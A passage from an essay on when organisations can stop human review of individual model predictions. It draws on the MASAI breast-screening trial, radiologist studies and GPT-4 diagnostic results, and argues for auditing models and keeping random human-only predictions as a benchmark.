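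A model can be excellent at predicting the wrong thing. Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths and serious illness, but it can find more cancers without preventing either if the extra ones are harmless. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told The Straits Times that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute measure because deaths take so long to evaluate. Similarly, a lender may want to know which loans will lose money but have a model that accurately predicts default. These differ because a loan may still be profitable if the borrower defaults on the last payment. Accuracy figures can't reveal this mistake because they measure how well the model does the task someone chose for it.

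### Should people stop reviewing each case?

If the most useful checks don't involve judging individual predictions, an organisation might reasonably stop having people review every case. The break-even rule implies that overriding a very accurate model usually adds errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did no better on average with the AI's predictions than without them, and took longer. On this view, radiologists would do more good by auditing the model, and a person who approves every case mainly provides reassurance.

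MASAI is the most obvious evidence against going that far. If every score of 10 had led to a recall, the hospitals would have recalled about 3,800 women in the AI group instead of 1,110. But this isn't a fair test of the AI alone, because a hospital without radiologists would choose a higher threshold for recall. The trial shows that one reader with AI can replace two without it for most women. Finding out whether the software could also replace the first reader would need another trial.

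The 92% that GPT-4 scored alone is also a poor guide to how it would do in real consultations, because the cases were written descriptions. Somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. In a real consultation, a doctor who stops thinking about the diagnosis may also stop asking the questions whose answers the model depends on.

The case for ending individual review is strongest when there are many predictions, outcomes arrive quickly and the overseer has no information that the model lacks. Routine sales forecasts for ordinary products come close to meeting these conditions, but chest X-rays don't if the radiologist has the patient's history and the model does not. Even with sales forecasts, a planner who learns that a customer has cancelled a large order should be able to change the affected forecast without reviewing the other 10,000.

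An organisation that stops reviewing cases should still have some people make predictions without the model, at least on a random sample of cases. Otherwise it will have no human predictions to compare with the model's, and may not notice if people become the better choice again.
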